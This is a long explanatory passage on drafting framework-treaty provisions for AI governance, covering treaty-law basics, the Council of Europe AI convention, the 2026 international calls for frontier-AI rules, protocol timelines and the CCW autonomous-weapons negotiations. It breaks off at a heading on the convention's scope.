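# Framework-treaty provisions for governing AI: principles, cooperation duties and information sharing

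## What a framework treaty is, and where AI treaty-making stands

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims, principles, general duties and institutions for a subject and leaves most of the detailed rules to later agreements. States have used the form for the ozone layer, climate change and tobacco control, usually because they agreed that a problem needed common action before they agreed on what to do. In the autumn of 2026, several governments and the UN Secretary-General pressed for common international arrangements on artificial intelligence, above all on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A framework convention is one form those arrangements could take. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the 2026 high-level week of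 the UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

Negotiators of such a treaty have to settle its general provisions early. These are the clauses on objective, scope, principles, cooperation, information sharing and review that apply throughout the text. Drafting or assessing them requires some vocabulary from treaty law.

### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement under international law between states, or between states and organisations such as the European Union. Negotiators agree on a text, and the conference or organisation that convened them adopts it. Adoption fixes the wording but binds nobody. Governments then sign the treaty, which shows political support and creates one limited legal duty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that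 it will not join.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to take on a treaty's obligations. In most countries the government needs parliament's approval first (in the United States, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate). A state that did not sign in time can usually accede later, which has the same effect. The treaty binds no state until it enters into force, normally after a set number of ratifications. The 1992 UN climate convention needed fifty and entered into force in March 1994, less than two years after its adoption.

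From that point the treaty binds only its parties, meaning the states that have ratified or acceded to it. The United States, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, so it never came under the protocol's emission limits.

Companies cannot ratify treaties, which matters more for AI than for most subjects because private firms build nearly all frontier models. To make developers test models before release, a treaty has to oblige the states where they operate to require testing, by statute or by licence. States can also join with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter a provision's effect for the state making them, unless the treaty forbids this. Even when many states have joined a treaty, they may therefore disagree considerably about its terms.

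### Frameworks, protocols and soft law

A protocol here means a later treaty made under a framework convention. It adds specific obligations for the states that join it, and it needs its own signatures, ratifications and entry into force. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its parties to research, exchange of information and "appropriate measures", but did not limit any chemical. The 1987 Montreal Protocol set dates and percentages for cutting the main ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI convention might oblige parties to cooperate in keeping frontier models under human control. A protocol might then forbid the release of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation until an independent evaluator has tested it.

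The word "framework" describes how detailed a treaty is and does not affect its legal force. An article of a framework convention binds a party just as an article of a protocol does. It may be so general that no one could show a breach, but drafters can avoid that fault. Diplomats also use "framework" for arrangements that are not treaties.

Soft law covers the declarations, codes and recommendations that states or companies endorse without legal obligation. Many of these address AI. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, as the first widely adopted global standard in the field. Governments can agree on soft law in weeks, companies can sign it alongside them, and treaties often reuse its wording later. But if a government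 ignores a declaration, other states have no legal claim against it.

### Conduct and result

Some treaty duties are obligations of conduct, which require a state to make a proper effort. Suppose an AI treaty requires each party to take all appropriate measures to prevent developers on its territory from releasing models that help users make biological weapons. A state with a serious licensing regime and a competent inspectorate meets that duty even if a developer still releases such a model, but a state with no regime at all is in breach before any harm occurs. The required standard of care, called due diligence, rises with the risk and with the state's means, so a rich country that hosts several frontier developers must do more than a poor one that hosts none.

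An obligation of result is a duty to bring about a stated outcome. For example, a clause could require each party to have in force, by 1 January 2029, a law that forbids the release of a frontier model without an independent test. A party without such a law by that date is in breach, even if its government introduced a bill and parliament voted it down.

A treaty's wording does not always show whether a duty requires a result or only best efforts. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read a state's "responsibility to ensure" that its contractors obey the rules as a duty of best efforts, even though "shall ensure" sounds like a guarantee. A drafter who wants to require a result should specify the act and the date by which it must be done.

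Governments sign obligations of conduct more readily than obligations of result, but obligations of conduct are much harder for other governments to enforce. To prove a breach, the complaining state has to show what the other government knew, what it could have done and what it did, and the other government holds most of that evidence. Treaties often address this problem by requiring results only for small procedural acts. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each party must prepare and communicate an emissions target, which is easy to verify, but it need only pursue measures "with the aim of achieving" that target. An AI treaty could similarly combine a firm deadline for reporting a serious incident with a looser duty to prevent one.

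### The general provisions in their usual order

Most framework conventions have roughly the same structure. The right-hand column of the table lists the matching articles of the main existing text, the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius.

| Provision | What it does | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Gives the parties' reasons and shared assumptions; creates no duties but guides interpretation | Preamble |
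| Objective | Names the purpose in whose light courts and diplomats read doubtful clauses | Article 1 |
| Definitions | Fix the meaning of key terms, such as "artificial intelligence system" | Article 2 |
| Scope | Settles which systems, activities and actors the treaty covers and which it leaves out | Article 3 |
| Principles | Set general standards, such as transparency or precaution, for carrying out the duties and writing later rules | Articles 6 to 13 |
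| General obligations | Set out what each party must do at home, for instance pass laws or require risk assessments | Articles 4, 5 and 16 |
| Cooperation | Obliges parties to consult, exchange information or negotiate in good faith | Article 25 |
| Reporting and notification | Requires periodic reports on a schedule and, in some treaties, prompt notice of incidents | Article 24, on periodic reports only |
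| Institutions | Create a conference of the parties, and often a secretariat and a scientific body | Article 23 |
| Review and compliance | Provide for regular re-examination of the treaty and a procedure for parties that fall short | Article 23 in part; no separate non-compliance procedure |
| Dispute settlement | Sends disagreements to negotiation, arbitration or a court | Article 29 |
| Amendments and protocols | Let the parties change the text or add to it | Article 28, on amendments |
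| Final clauses | Govern signature, entry into force, reservations and withdrawal | Articles 30 to 36 |

The order of these provisions varies a little between treaties, but this has no legal effect. The climate convention defines its terms before stating its objective, and the Council of Europe's negotiators put general obligations ahead of principles.

### The Council of Europe convention: signed, not in force

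The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024, about two years after negotiations began, and states could sign it from 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep activities across the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The calls of 2026 stem from a different concern, the loss of control or the misuse of frontier models. Exemptions, above all for national security, narrow the convention further.

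Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the signatories as fifteen Council of Europe member states, the European Union, and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. New signatures have slowed, since Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted sixteen countries and the EU after the first year, and only four more countries have signed since.

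Only the European Union has ratified the convention so far, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Because the EU is not a member state, four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states. If all four arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force by 1 April 2027.

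The convention is not in force, but some websites misreport its status. Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), in an August 2025 update, reports that the treaty had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France and Norway, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch database lists the United Kingdom and Norway as signatories that have not ratified, and does not list France as a signatory in its own right. A treaty register is therefore worth checking before relying on secondary accounts.

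### What governments called for in the autumn of 2026

The United Nations already has two bodies for AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion among all member states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides evidence, but neither can make rules. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel released its preliminary report there, as Hickok and colleagues recount. Between September and November, leaders asked for more than these bodies provide in three written statements and a series of speeches, none of them legally binding.

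Finland and Norway acted first, with a statement on 21 September published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders had signed at launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore and the President of the European Commission. No one from the United States, China, India,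 Japan, France or the United Kingdom was on the launch list.

Press reports have overstated this call. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes it as a demand for binding government oversight, but the call does not contain the words "binding" or "treaty".

The speech that came closest to proposing a framework treaty, and Garekar's main subject, was given on 26 September by Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who urged the General Assembly to explore every option, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Balakrishnan said AI may also need an international institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for telecommunications, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. The minister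 thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt, and argued for testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and means of intervening when they misbehave. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called at the same session for a common international legal framework. Singapore's suggestion is more precise, but exploring an idea still falls short of tabling a draft. The model treaty texts that exist come from researchers and campaigners.

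The Paris Call of 9 November is the longest of these documents and the only one that companies signed. In the version on the Dutch government's site, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to the accountability of everyone involved according to their role, and to information sharing and early warning. Some commitments are firmer than others. Signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and developers commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. The text provides for outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism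 would help". In a treaty, the publication clause would be an obligation of result, while the incident clauses would create no obligation to act.

Counts of the signatories differ because the call stayed open. The first-day list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The next day's Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Canadian text refers to urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch text adds verification. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel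 Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Macron was speaking by video to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN held on 23 November. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to draw up within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. The summit's own document,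 the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

The scope of Guterres's request is less clear than the headlines suggest. In another passage from the same day, quoted by allAfrica, Guterres asked only that states "begin discussions" on such a framework. Guterres also did not call it a treaty. The next day, before the Security Council, Guterres repeated the call for a multilateral framework and separately urged negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres probably left the legal term out of the call on general AI risk on purpose, to keep a non-binding outcome open.

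A year is a short but not absurd time to negotiate a treaty. Negotiators of the climate convention first met in February 1991 and adopted a text fifteen months later, but they had a mandate from the General Assembly, and nobody yet has one for AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor, whom member states had not chosen at the time of the summit, will be in office for most of the year.

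The larger obstacle is the absence of the United States and China. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, and its present government prefers voluntary measures. In September, President Donald Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, The Express Tribune reports. China has not signed the convention and does not appear on the published lists of signatories to either of the autumn's declarations. Garekar mentions early efforts by the two governments to set up a bilateral dialogue on AI safety. Without them, a treaty could oblige its parties to regulate the models sold and used on their own territory, but it would affect most frontier developers only as a condition of doing business there. Macron argued at Bridgetown for much the same approach, with agreement to the Paris Call's principles as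 a condition of market access.

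## Choosing the form: a framework, a single-purpose treaty or a mixture

Before drafting general clauses, negotiators have to decide how detailed the first treaty will be. A bare framework convention would leave every specific rule to a protocol. A single-purpose treaty would deal fully with one problem, such as the training of very large models, and provide no institutions or procedures for anything else. A mixed treaty would cover the whole subject in general terms and add firm duties where states already agree. Governments could also rely on soft law and existing institutions instead of a new treaty. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree mainly about how soon the world needs binding rules and how soon rival governments could agree on them.

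### The case for each form

The main attraction of a bare framework is that governments could sign one soon. General duties demand little of states, so those that distrust each other can join the same treaty and keep negotiating within it. Without such a framework, the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas suggest in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, while China gathered countries of the Global South around a rival treaty with strong duties to share AI's benefits. One convention with general commitments on both subjects could keep both groups in the same treaty. Some Chinese institutions appear to want a common regime. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and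 several Chinese research institutes, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations.

A framework also makes it harder for powerful governments to choose new negotiating partners for each issue, because every party has a right to take part in the next round. The framework's general duties usually set a minimum, so ambitious governments can go further. Because the detail comes later, negotiators can base it on better evidence than they have now.

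Villalobos and Maas also set out the objections to a framework convention. Governments may treat its minimum requirements as all they need to do, or ratify it and then refuse its protocols. The treaty would then create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. Nele Matz-Lück, a treaty-law specialist whose work they draw on, argues that states usually settle for a framework because they are deadlocked. If so, they will face the same deadlock when they negotiate the first protocol.

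Supporters of a single-purpose treaty think the most serious dangers are specific enough, and near enough, to regulate directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most of those with detailed safety rules would enforce them by treaty. Its own proposal, a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", would require audits of every model above a set size, and states would have to halt a model's development if public AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

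A narrow treaty also suits bargains in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. Villalobos and Maas point out that the duties in a framework convention normally bind each party whatever the others do. But a government is unlikely to slow its own AI developers unless it can see its rivals slowing theirs, and arms-control treaties make that exchange explicit. Such a treaty can start with very few parties. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on the most powerful models, proposes starting with the United States and China and then adding the European Union.

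Narrow treaties can also be concluded quickly. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 did so in December 1997. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and several European states have recently withdrawn because of threats from Russia (Al-Monitor, 2026). The absence of the United States and China would leave a much bigger gap in an AI treaty than in the landmine ban. A hurried text can also be hard to correct, because states rarely manage to amend multilateral treaties.

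Villalobos and Maas favour the mixture. Their convention would cover most international AI issues, including safety standards, joint research, benefit-sharing and emergency response. Where states agree, it would impose specific obligations and set up at least a basic system for checking compliance, which the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. On other issues, it would list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps within set periods, and leave room for unforeseen subjects.

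The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste is one precedent for a mixed treaty. It regulates waste shipments in detail but left liability for accidents to a later protocol. The parties adopted that protocol in December 1999, but twenty-five years later it still lacked the ratifications needed to enter into force. A mixed treaty thus lets the firm duties in its main text take effect without waiting for the subjects that negotiators postpone, but it does little to settle those subjects. Even if the treaty sets a deadline for the parties to meet and bargain in good faith, they may still fail to agree.

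The mixture also depends on finding points of real agreement. Villalobos and Maas rely partly on two 2024 General Assembly resolutions that endorse "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but states conceded nothing by accepting that wording. Villalobos and Maas also suggest bans on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that anyone could easily misuse. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban on long-range planning would affect existing products and would probably meet more resistance today than in 2024. Procedural duties are better candidates for agreement. The Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November both mention incident reporting and independent evaluation, and a treaty could turn parts of these into obligations with deadlines.

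Other scholars doubt that any of this is feasible soon. In 2024 Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed to geopolitical competition, differences between American, Chinese and European policy, and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying treaties. According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, Klein and Patrick would strengthen the "regime complex", the loose collection of UN bodies, clubs such as the G7, technical standards organisations and safety institutes that already deal with AI. Different states would join different parts of it. Declarations and shared norms would come first and could help prepare for treaties. Huw Roberts and colleagues take a similar view and add that an expert body could informally lead the effort by identifying common goals and helping institutions exchange information and form partnerships.

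Both groups cite climate policy, where treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies and private coalitions work side by side. The comparison only partly supports them, because a framework convention has been central to that arrangement since 1992. Still, governments can apply soft law while they negotiate a treaty. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a partial remedy for soft law's lack of legal force. An international AI organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

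### What the model texts settle and what they postpone

Apart from the Council of Europe convention, the available models come from researchers. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, comes closest to a bare framework. The agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in 2025 is the furthest from one. MIRI is an American group that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, too dangerous to build with present methods.

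| Text | Objective | General duties | Institutions | Matters for later decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Apply common principles, provide remedies, assess and manage risks | Conference of the parties | Much of the detail, including how each party deals with private companies; no list of protocols |
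| CIGI framework, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "Beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity | Broad principles to guide cooperation; few specific duties | Conference of the parties; five more bodies under a safety protocol | Nine possible protocols, with public safety as an early priority |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues | Reduce the risks of advanced general-purpose AI | Audit large models and their developers; pause development if the risk is unacceptable | International network of AI safety institutes | The level of the size threshold and the methods of evaluation |
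| MIRI draft agreement | Prevent the premature creation of superintelligence | Cap the scale of training, monitor advanced chips, restrict some research | Technical body to verify compliance | Revision of the technical limits |

The Munich Draft is an academic proposal for a convention on AI, data and human rights. It is closer in subject to the Council of Europe convention than to the three proposals on advanced AI.

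The CIGI proposal places nearly all its substance in the protocols, which would cover access to AI tools, AI for global public goods, the sharing of economic gains, public safety, concentration of power, manipulation by highly persuasive systems, military use, legitimate decision-making, and public reflection on future AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues advise leaving most new institutions to the protocols as well, so that states can agree on the convention quickly. They put safety first because harm could be catastrophic, could arrive within a few years, and would threaten every society.

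The proposed safety protocol sorts AI systems by risk. Systems with negligible global risk need no common rules. Those with manageable risk need a licence under common standards, which national authorities could issue. Only a joint international laboratory may develop systems with higher but still tolerable risk, which removes the temptation to cut corners in a race. Nobody may develop a system of unacceptable risk until better safeguards exist. A council would make political decisions, a scientific commission would assess risks, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

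Cass-Beggs and colleagues test this design against two opposite futures. If capabilities grew slowly and methods of control improved, national licensing would cover most of what needed regulating. If capabilities grew fast without reliable control, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could. The protocol could therefore stay in place while its effect changed greatly. But the convention alone would impose none of these rules, so a government could join it, attend its meetings and never accept a limit on any model. The proposal sets no date for the protocol beyond "as soon as possible".

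The two narrow treaties avoid protocols by giving technical bodies the power to adjust the rules. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, safety institutes would set and revise the threshold for audits and decide how to calculate it. This is much faster than negotiating and ratifying a new agreement, but parliaments would have to accept in advance that officials will change the rules, and many will hesitate. Drafters can reduce this concern by stating the purpose and limits of the power in the treaty itself, and by letting the conference of the parties overturn a decision within a fixed period.

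The choice of form also involves membership. The Council of Europe's AI convention is open to the states that took part in drafting it, but any other state outside the organisation needs the unanimous consent of the parties to join. Villalobos and Maas doubt that many governments that had little part in the negotiations will want to sign. They cite the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which India has declined to sign and Brazil stayed out of until 2022, in part because neither had helped to negotiate it. They also object that much of the AI convention repeats existing international duties and that little of it addresses risks from advanced models. Adding a protocol on frontier AI to this convention would save some drafting time but start from a narrow membership. A UN convention open to every state would avoid that problem, but the negotiation would be larger and slower.

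### How long protocols have taken

States have used the two-step method for more than forty years. The relevant interval runs from the adoption of the framework to the day a later agreement enters into force. The Paris Agreement served as a protocol under the climate convention, although it is not formally called one.

| Framework convention and its adoption | Later agreement | Adopted | In force | Total interval |
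|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (Vienna), March 1985 | Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate change, May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 12 years 9 months |
| Climate change, May 1992 | Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 24 years 6 months |
| Biological diversity, May 1992 | Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms | January 2000 | September 2003 | 11 years 4 months |
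| Biological diversity, May 1992 | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources | October 2010 | October 2014 | 22 years 5 months |
| Tobacco control, May 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade | November 2012 | September 2018 | 15 years 4 months |

All of these agreements except the Montreal Protocol took at least eleven years. Villalobos and Maas compare entry-into-force dates instead and find a gap of only about four months for ozone. That gap makes the method look faster than it was, because the Vienna Convention itself took three and a half years to enter into force. The thirty months between the two adoptions are a better measure of how fast the negotiators worked.

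Slow ratification caused much of the delay elsewhere. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol within six years of the climate convention, but it took more than seven more years to enter into force. It needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States declined to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004. The Paris Agreement had a similar double threshold, based on global emissions, and met it in under eleven months. It was easier to accept because each country chooses its own emissions target. If an AI protocol required ratification by the states hosting most frontier developers, one or two governments could keep it out of force for everyone, as with Kyoto.

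The tobacco convention set practical rules without waiting for its protocol, so it was less slow than the table suggests. It requires each party, within three years of being bound, to have health warnings that cover at least 30 per cent of the main display areas of cigarette packs. It also gives parties five years to ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow. It leaves governments much more freedom on other subjects, such as taxation. In effect it is a mixed treaty, and it supports Villalobos and Maas's design better than the Basel Convention does, because its most practical rules are in the main text.

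### Why ozone moved fast

Governments negotiating on ozone had tried to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, in time for the Vienna conference. When they failed, the conference asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks and to convene a new conference, if possible in 1987. The first protocol therefore already had a subject, a convenor and a target date when states adopted the framework.

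Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, but the finding made delay harder to defend. The industry's position also changed. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The big producers had the means to develop substitutes and could expect to sell them. The United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans since 1978 and wanted its competitors to face similar rules. The protocol's trade measures also gave countries outside it a reason to join.

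Frontier AI shares one of these advantages, because a small number of companies build the leading models, but it lacks the most important one. CFC producers could switch to another product and keep their customers, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell. Governments also see advanced AI, unlike refrigerants, as a source of military and economic power. The Montreal timetable is therefore an optimistic guide for an AI protocol. Drafters can still copy its procedure by naming the first protocol, its convenor and its date when they adopt the convention.

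If governments met Guterres's timetable and adopted a framework convention in November 2027, the first protocol would bind its parties in August 2031 at the Montreal pace, in August 2040 at the Kyoto pace, or in March 2043 at the pace of the tobacco protocol. By comparison, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the present wave of AI policy, on 30 November 2022, less than four years before the Bridgetown summit of 23 November 2026.

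Technical limits may need revision even sooner. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise thresholds based on computing power as often as every couple of months. No protocol can be revised that often, but some treaties contain faster procedures. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratifications. They vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the adjustment binds every party after six months. Negotiators of an AI treaty could put numerical limits in an annex and adopt a similar rule for changing them.

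### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments can also adopt a treaty and leave its hardest issue for later. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), did this when it adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It left unresolved the dispute over what countries should receive in return for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Many developing countries feared that they would share this material and then have to wait for the vaccines that companies made from it.

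The agreement sets out the principle of an exchange. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But negotiators could not agree on how the system would work, including the terms of the contracts, and left these details to an annex. The Assembly asked a working group to present a draft annex at its May 2026 session.

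The agreement does not open for signature until the Assembly has adopted that annex, and it then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force. Anyone citing it as law should check that both have happened. By contrast, states could ratify the climate convention and begin reporting their emissions years before they agreed on the Kyoto targets.

Making signature depend on the annex protects countries that want something in return for sharing pathogens. They do not have to accept a duty to share before they know what they will receive, and richer countries cannot take the parts they like and lose interest in the rest. But it also delays provisions on prevention, surveillance and health workers, which have little to do with the dispute.

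Negotiators of an AI convention are likely to face a similar bargain. Countries without frontier developers have reason to seek access to models, computing power and expertise in return for supporting common safety rules, and both the Finnish and Norwegian call and Guterres's proposal include some help for them. If negotiators cannot settle the terms in a year, they will have to decide whether to delay the rest of the treaty. As a compromise, duties that benefit everyone, such as warning other states of a dangerous incident, could take effect at once, while the more demanding duties would be suspended until the parties adopt an annex on access. Developing countries would lose some leverage, so they would probably want a firm date and a voting rule for the annex.

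### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The most recent attempt to add AI rules to an existing framework, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The CCW restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war, according to the Swiss Mission in Geneva. Governments adopted the first three protocols with the convention, and a state must accept at least two to become a party. Drafters of an AI convention could include a similar requirement to prevent states from joining only the framework.

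Parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts met formally for thirty days to discuss possible elements of an instrument. According to a UN transcript, the group's mandate was to work by consensus and "without prejudging" the instrument's "nature", so the experts could not settle whether it would be binding. Al-Monitor reported that the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, told reporters in March 2026 that the talks would realistically miss Guterres's target of a binding instrument that year.

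The experts agreed on a set of elements in September, and more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty. In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed talks on a sixth protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that they wanted twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. When the seven states made their proposal, the press was already reporting civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons.

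The proposal went to the CCW's review conference in November, where the consensus rule determined the outcome. Under this rule, a conference adopts a decision only if no participating state formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass, but any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. A state that is content with the existing law has little reason to compromise, because failure leaves that law in place. States can also use the rule to hold up the meeting itself. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, recalls that at earlier meetings some states refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked the participation of observers.

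*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes to the text through the week. Løvold supports a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in private. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority still supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed words, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

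On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", but few delegates seemed to know what that meant under a convention that was already a framework. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed.

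The conference finally asked the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

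Thöni's defence has some force. The experts now have a mandate to draft text, and the states with the most advanced weapons are still taking part. But the mandate lets any of those states block the text in 2028, or stop it from becoming law, just as they blocked negotiations in 2026.

A different voting rule might have changed the result. Jurist reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them are parties to the CCW, they make up just over three quarters of its membership. The tobacco convention allows its parties to adopt a protocol by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting, once all efforts at consensus have failed. The count suggests that talks could have started under such a rule, but it does not prove that a protocol would have passed, because states open to negotiating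 might not have voted for the finished text.

The safest time to settle how an AI convention's protocols will be negotiated and adopted is before the first conference of the parties. If the convention names the first protocols, sets dates for the talks and requires the parties to "negotiate" them, a reluctant government cannot later block the talks from starting by withholding its consent. The convention also needs a voting rule for cases where consensus fails. The parties to the climate convention never agreed on one for most substantive decisions, and after more than thirty years they still make those decisions by consensus. Opponents of a strong AI treaty will probably ask for the same arrangement. Supporters, who may be tempted to accept it to keep the United States and China in the negotiations, would get more from reminding both governments that a protocol adopted over their objections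 would not bind them unless they ratified it.

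## Setting the scope: which systems, which actors, which exemptions

A treaty's scope clause limits what all its later duties can achieve. An obligation to test AI models accomplishes little if the treaty covers only government agencies, because companies build nearly all the most capable models. An exemption for research could leave a model unregulated until its release. Scope was the most contentious issue in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that observed the talks. Articles 2 and 3 of the convention set out the agreed scope, and anyone drafting a wider treaty will probably start from their wording.

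### Which systems the convention covers

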